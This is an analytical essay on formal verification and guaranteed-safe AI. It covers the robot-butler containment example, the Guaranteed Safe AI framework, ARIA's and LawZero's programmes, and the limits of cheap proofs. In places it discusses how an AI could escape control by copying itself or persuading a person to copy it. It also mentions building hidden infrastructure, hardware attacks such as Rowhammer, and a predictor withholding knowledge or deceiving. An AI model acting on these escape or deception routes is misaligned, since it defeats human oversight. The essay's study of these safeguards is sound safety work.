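A language model could trivially turn any network into a verified program by writing code that multiplies inputs by the network's weights and proving that the code does this correctly. The program would contain the weights as a very large table. The proof would rule out arithmetic errors, but it would not show whether the network recognises glasses. Converting a network into a program helps only if the program replaces the weights with steps that someone can reason about.

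No one appears to have tested Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can put a larger share of their knowledge into code. Experimenters could ask successive models to write programs for tasks that networks do well, from reading handwritten digits to describing photographs, without using large tables of numbers. They could then compare the programs with the networks on new examples. The results would support the conjecture if each generation of models closed more of the gap, and would count against it if progress came only on tasks such as addition and scheduling.

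Verified programs have a more immediate use in the software around a neural network. Russell wanted proof that AI systems will not copy themselves onto other computers. Whether a system can do so depends partly on the code that controls its access to files and connections, a kind of code that language models can now help to verify. A proof about that code would hold for any network, however opaque, that can act only through it, but would not rule out the network persuading a person to copy it.

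## Whether the properties that matter can be stated formally

An AI can escape by persuading a person to copy it, without violating any theorem about its own software. Yudkowsky's type-gap objection was that safety proofs in general would have this weakness, even for a machine with readable beliefs and goals. Omohundro's example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises is a useful test because its rule sounds easy to state.

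### A robot that must stay at home

Let R(t) be the region of space that the robot's body fills at time t, and let P be the premises. The specification is

R(t) ⊆ P for every t from 0 to T

which means that the whole body stays inside the premises for as long as the guarantee lasts. The robot's program cannot check this directly, because it has only an estimate of the robot's position and a stored map. Engineers can prove something narrower about the code. Whenever the calculated distance from the robot's centre to the mapped boundary is less than a margin m, the program applies the brakes and keeps them on until someone fetches the robot.

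The specification follows from that theorem only with further assumptions, each of which reduces the margin. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second.

| Subject | Assumption | Share of the margin | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The estimated position is within 0.2 m of the true one | 0.2 m | Someone moves a beacon that the robot navigates by |
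| Map | The stored boundary is within 0.1 m of the real one | 0.1 m | The owner sells part of the garden |
| Hardware | The program checks every 0.1 s, and the brakes respond within another 0.1 s | 0.2 m | The processor overheats and slows down |
| Physics | Each second of braking takes at least 1 m/s off the robot's speed | 0.5 m | The robot drives onto loose gravel |
| Body | No part of the robot is more than 0.3 m from its centre | 0.3 m | The robot is carrying a broom |

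The shares add up to 1.3 metres, which is enough of a margin. Whenever the program calculates a distance of 1.3 metres or more, the robot's centre is actually at least 1 metre from the boundary. The robot can travel 0.2 metres before the brakes take effect and 0.5 metres while they slow it down, which leaves 0.3 metres for its body. If gravel halves the braking force, the robot needs 1 metre to brake and may end up half a metre outside the boundary, even though the proof about the program is still correct.

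Nothing in the table depends on how the robot decides what to do. The figures would be the same whether its planner was readable code or a language model behind a runtime shield. Omohundro was not very worried about this kind of work. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that the creator of any system already has an informal argument for why it will behave as intended, and that formal versions of mathematicians' arguments are perhaps five times as long.

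Deciding what "leave the premises" should cover is harder. The formula does not cover a robot that throws a parcel over the fence or sends its software to a neighbour's robot. If a visitor carried the robot out, that would violate the specification even though its motors never ran. The owner probably cares about theft, injury and nuisance, and uses staying at home as a proxy for avoiding them. If the house were on fire, she might want the robot to leave. A robot that can talk could also ask the visitor to take it out, and Omohundro said in 2021 that he was not sure how to constrain a system's use of language.

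### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* generalises this approach into a framework. In the robot example, the world model is the set of assumptions in the table, the specification is the formula, and the verifier checks that the program and a margin of 1.3 metres are enough to satisfy it. Without a world model, a proof can relate a system's outputs only to its inputs, not to what happens afterwards. The paper's definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than could really happen.

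The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones; 3: such models after a full audit by experts | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
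| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: the opinion of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic in which neural networks define some terms; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: the same, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

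In the framework, only verifiers at level 8 or above give a strong guarantee. The robot's specification belongs at level 3 and its verifier at level 9. The framework places handwritten world models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous here because the braking figure comes from measurements rather than a proof about physics.

A guarantee can also take account of doubts about the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps will satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

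(1 − ε)ⁿ

The robot's program checks its position ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day. If ε, the chance that the model is wrong at each step, is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 42 per cent chance of a day without a violation. To guarantee 99 per cent for a whole year, ε would have to be about one in 31 billion. The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model does not always lead to an escape. But the proof does not provide a value for ε, so someone has to find one from experience with robots on real floors.

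### Which part would need new machine learning

The framework does not depend on how developers built the AI it controls. Like a runtime shield, it surrounds an existing model, which can remain opaque. To that extent, it requires no new machine learning paradigm.

The world model requires new methods when the surroundings are too complicated for engineers to describe by hand. Language models much like today's could write the description as code that includes probabilities. A more ambitious approach, used in Bengio's Scientist AI, is to learn a probability distribution over many possible theories. This protects against being confidently wrong in new situations, because theories that fit the same data can still make different predictions about an unfamiliar case. Calculating the distribution exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers train networks to approximate it. Training would still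 use gradient descent, but it would produce a set of explicit theories, which is a much larger change than training a classifier against a worst-case bound.

People are the hardest part of a robot's surroundings to model, since an accurate model of a human would amount to an AGI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This keeps the model readable but makes the robot very cautious. Suppose the butler must stop before anyone can touch it, and a person may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed, in which time it travels 0.7 metres and the person 2.4. It must therefore brake whenever anyone comes within about 3 metres of touching it, and can bring someone tea only by creeping the last part of the way.

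Supporters of the framework accept that it is most likely to fail by producing a system that does nothing. They expect this problem not to arise for some valuable jobs, such as installing solar panels without hurting animals, using a robot that speaks to people only from a fixed script.

The specification may need learned parts too. At level 4, a neural network decides what counts as a glass or an injury, so a proof about the rule is only as reliable as the network's classifications. An AI that searches hard for permitted actions may also find cases where the network is wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Specifying the whole system sometimes avoids the difficulty. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a person even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The world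 model then has to include how often the car's vision misses someone, so the safety argument still depends on the unreadable network.

### What the models leave out

Critics of the framework point to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis puts software at roughly 20 per cent of the total risk, so perfect verification of the code would leave the other 80 per cent. Makers of self-driving cars have also invested heavily in formal methods, but none of their cars comes with a proof that it will not crash.

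The critics' other main example is biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and a scan of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. On this view, people could know the laws of physics perfectly and still be unable to predict what a new virus would do to someone.

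*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains an easy and a hard version of the DNA proposal. The easy version is a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could write a rule that no order may contain a long stretch of any sequence on a forbidden list, and verify the program that checks orders against the list. The rule would miss a newly designed virus. It could also miss a known virus whose proteins were encoded by different DNA, because most amino acids have several DNA codes and a protein of 100 amino acids can typically be encoded in more than 10³⁰ ways. The hard version would verify that the risk of harm from any given sequence stays below a set bound. The critics' figures about cells and brains apply to this version, and the framework doesn't explain how to address them.

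Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, says in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verifying the safety of DNA would take a thousand years of progress, since scientists do not know what about 40 per cent of human RNA does. He accepts formal verification as one tool among several, but thinks the framework only replaces the problem of arguing that an AI is safe with the problem of arguing that a world model is accurate. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and explaining why they think it won't.

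The framework's defenders answer that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to people who prefer informal argument, but a weaker one to people who prefer testing. Driving the robot around a real garden for a week would expose it to the gravel even if the table's writers had not thought to include it.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world it acts in can be modelled accurately. But the AI might be the only one with an accurate model, in a form nobody could audit. The AI would also need to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification is supposed to forbid.

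Hatfield-Dodds raises a separate objection about competition. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so he expects developers to keep using networks for those tasks. He also argues that a harmless tool becomes an agent as soon as someone keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. The objection counts against replacing networks with verified programs, but it is weaker against the framework, which keeps the network and checks its outputs. The framework's cost per system should also fall once the first specifications and verifiers exist. The checks still make a product slower or more cautious than a rival without them, as the tea-carrying robot shows.

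### Stronger adversaries and more mathematical machines

Omohundro agreed with most of the critics' specific points but not with their conclusion. He thought it a mistake to judge the future of formal methods by their limited use in the past, because AI would soon both produce far more powerful attackers and become far better at mathematics. He also stressed that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design machines that can be proved safe.

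The proofs of 2026 confirmed Omohundro's forecast about mathematics, but his confidence about physics is harder to assess. He holds that the known laws completely describe everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. A sceptic replied that engineers in practice choose different approximations for each problem, guided by measurement, and that nobody has derived the details of how water freezes from the fundamental laws alone. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because even if Omohundro is right that the laws are complete, a proof about the robot also requires information about where the gravel is.

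The argument from stronger attackers shows that proofs would be more valuable, but not that they would be easier to get. Attackers also have good reason to look for whatever the model omits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that people have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. One such method, Rowhammer, reads the same row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the next row, which ordinary models of programs don't allow for. The proposed remedy is to verify sensors, memory and processors as well, with physics-based proofs and a protocol that reveals tampering.

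Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of theorem. One is that a particular system withstands anything an attacker can do through its inputs. Engineers can state this property formally because they know what their own system is for. The other is that a particular agent does no harm to anything else. A program that sends only ordinary requests to a database could still trigger an undiscovered flaw in a server on another continent. A proof that rules this out would need a model of every system the program might reach. Harm to living things or to public opinion is even harder to model.

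Omohundro says he is concentrating on protecting infrastructure against attack, which requires the first kind of theorem. A critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge and said that his long-term designs depend on all AI systems running on a single proven infrastructure.

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a related objection to another guest, who wanted to use AI only on well-specified problems. He said that an AI weak enough for people to check its work would be too weak to save the world, since nobody can reliably foresee what a DNA sequence for a new protein will do. He sets that standard because he believes someone has to prevent a catastrophe with AI, so a manufacturer that wants a safe butler does not need to meet it.

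### ARIA's change of course

The largest public test of the framework is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed it from its start in 2024. ARIA (2025) told applicants that the programme aimed to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks every output, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should be used only this way.

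One part of the programme was to fund specialised machine learning. ARIA (2025) invited proposals by 1 October 2025 for a team that would work from early 2026 until the end of 2027, but then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen no team, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money, £18 million, went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

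Nora Ammann later took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but would let existing ones finish. In one of these, a team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams that would either build and verify security-critical components or attack them.

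ARIA's decision is good evidence about one part of Yudkowsky's claim, because people who had planned to pay for new machine learning concluded that proof-writing did not need it. The move away from physical systems is weaker evidence. It took the programme from problems where the world model is hard to build to ones where it is comparatively easy, but ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failure to model supply chains or power grids. ARIA does not appear to have published a demonstration of the original gatekeeper working on a physical system.

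The new plan also considers how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, a question the critics had raised. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests borrowing from cryptography and supply-chain security.

### LawZero's honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is attempting a larger change to machine learning. LawZero (2025) says the design of its Scientist AI moves beyond imitating people, which is how current language models begin their training. Scientist AI is meant to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, and to block the action if the estimate is too high. LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

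A threshold is easy to apply if the probabilities are right, but different theories may fit the same evidence and give different probabilities of harm. *Pietro Greiner*, a page from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, summarises a 2025 conference paper on this problem. The paper derives limits on the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory is true, by searching for a cautious theory that is still plausible.

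Suppose, for example, that three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and predict harm from an action with probabilities of 0.1, 2 and 90 per cent. The average risk is about 1.2 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5 per cent would allow this one. A more cautious guardrail uses the worst prediction from any plausible theory, meaning one whose probability reaches a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 per cent, the worst prediction is 2 per cent and the guardrail allows the action. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the worst prediction is 90 per cent and the guardrail blocks it. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the true theory has to be among those considered. The paper ends with open problems that remain to be solved before its theorems can be turned into a practical guardrail.

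The estimates are useful only if they reflect the predictor's actual beliefs. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes separating what an AI believes from what a person would say, so that users can ask for the belief. He argues that the system might withhold knowledge, but that users could trust it when it expressed high confidence. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for this design. The full argument is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), where Bengio and 15 colleagues argue that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

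Their guarantees cover the predictor and would not prevent someone from building an agent out of it. They also answer Yudkowsky's objection differently than the robot's margin does. Nobody would define harm in a formula, because the predictor would already understand the word. On the framework's scale this is close to level 2, ordinary language that an AI interprets, and the theorem about honesty would have to make up for the missing definition. An honest predictor can still be wrong, and its idea of harm may differ from its users'. There appears to be no public test of the guarantees on a large trained model, and critics doubt that the approach will be ready in time to matter.

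### When proofs become cheap

Engineers who verify ordinary software met the same problem in 2026, once language models had made proofs easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company and so have an interest in the matter, divide the problem into two questions that a proof-checker cannot answer: whether the formal model matches the code, and whether the specification matches what people want.

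In one example of the first problem, researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several servers. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook description of the method etcd uses. Its formal model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. The leading AI models in that test almost always wrote grammatical formal descriptions, but the descriptions scored only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

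A 2026 experiment illustrates the second problem. Researchers gave a translation model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translated it into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Using another language model as a reviewer helps only partly, since when researchers tried this on program specifications, the reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

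Engineers can greatly reduce the mismatch between model and code by translating the code with a program that follows fixed rules, or by running the model and the code on the same inputs and comparing the results. They have no such procedure for checking whether a specification matches what people want. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple, well-defined job, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose quality no formula describes. He would like people to say which properties of their software they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified". Readers used to be able to assume that a proved property wasn't trivial, because nobody would spend years proving a trivial one, but they can't assume this when a proof takes an afternoon.

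### What a readable model would add

A new representation could help with the parts of a safety argument that come from learning. If the butler learned its map and its rules of motion in readable form, an engineer could compare them with the garden. If it learned a readable definition of a glass, a rule about glasses would be more useful. Readable beliefs would also allow a different kind of specification. Nobody can write down which advice is harmful, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this requires a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs, which is difficult when they are spread across unreadable vectors.

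A readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable AI that acts skilfully in it, and the framework needs only the world model to be readable. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. A garden is harder to model than chess, though, because nobody has written down its rules.

The other assumptions in the robot's table would not change. Making the program readable would not improve the robot's brakes or keep its clock from failing. The owner would still have to decide whether the robot may leave during a fire. Readable rules might help an engineer notice that gravel was missing, like the wet floor in the corridor example, but someone would then have to take the robot outside and measure how far it slides.
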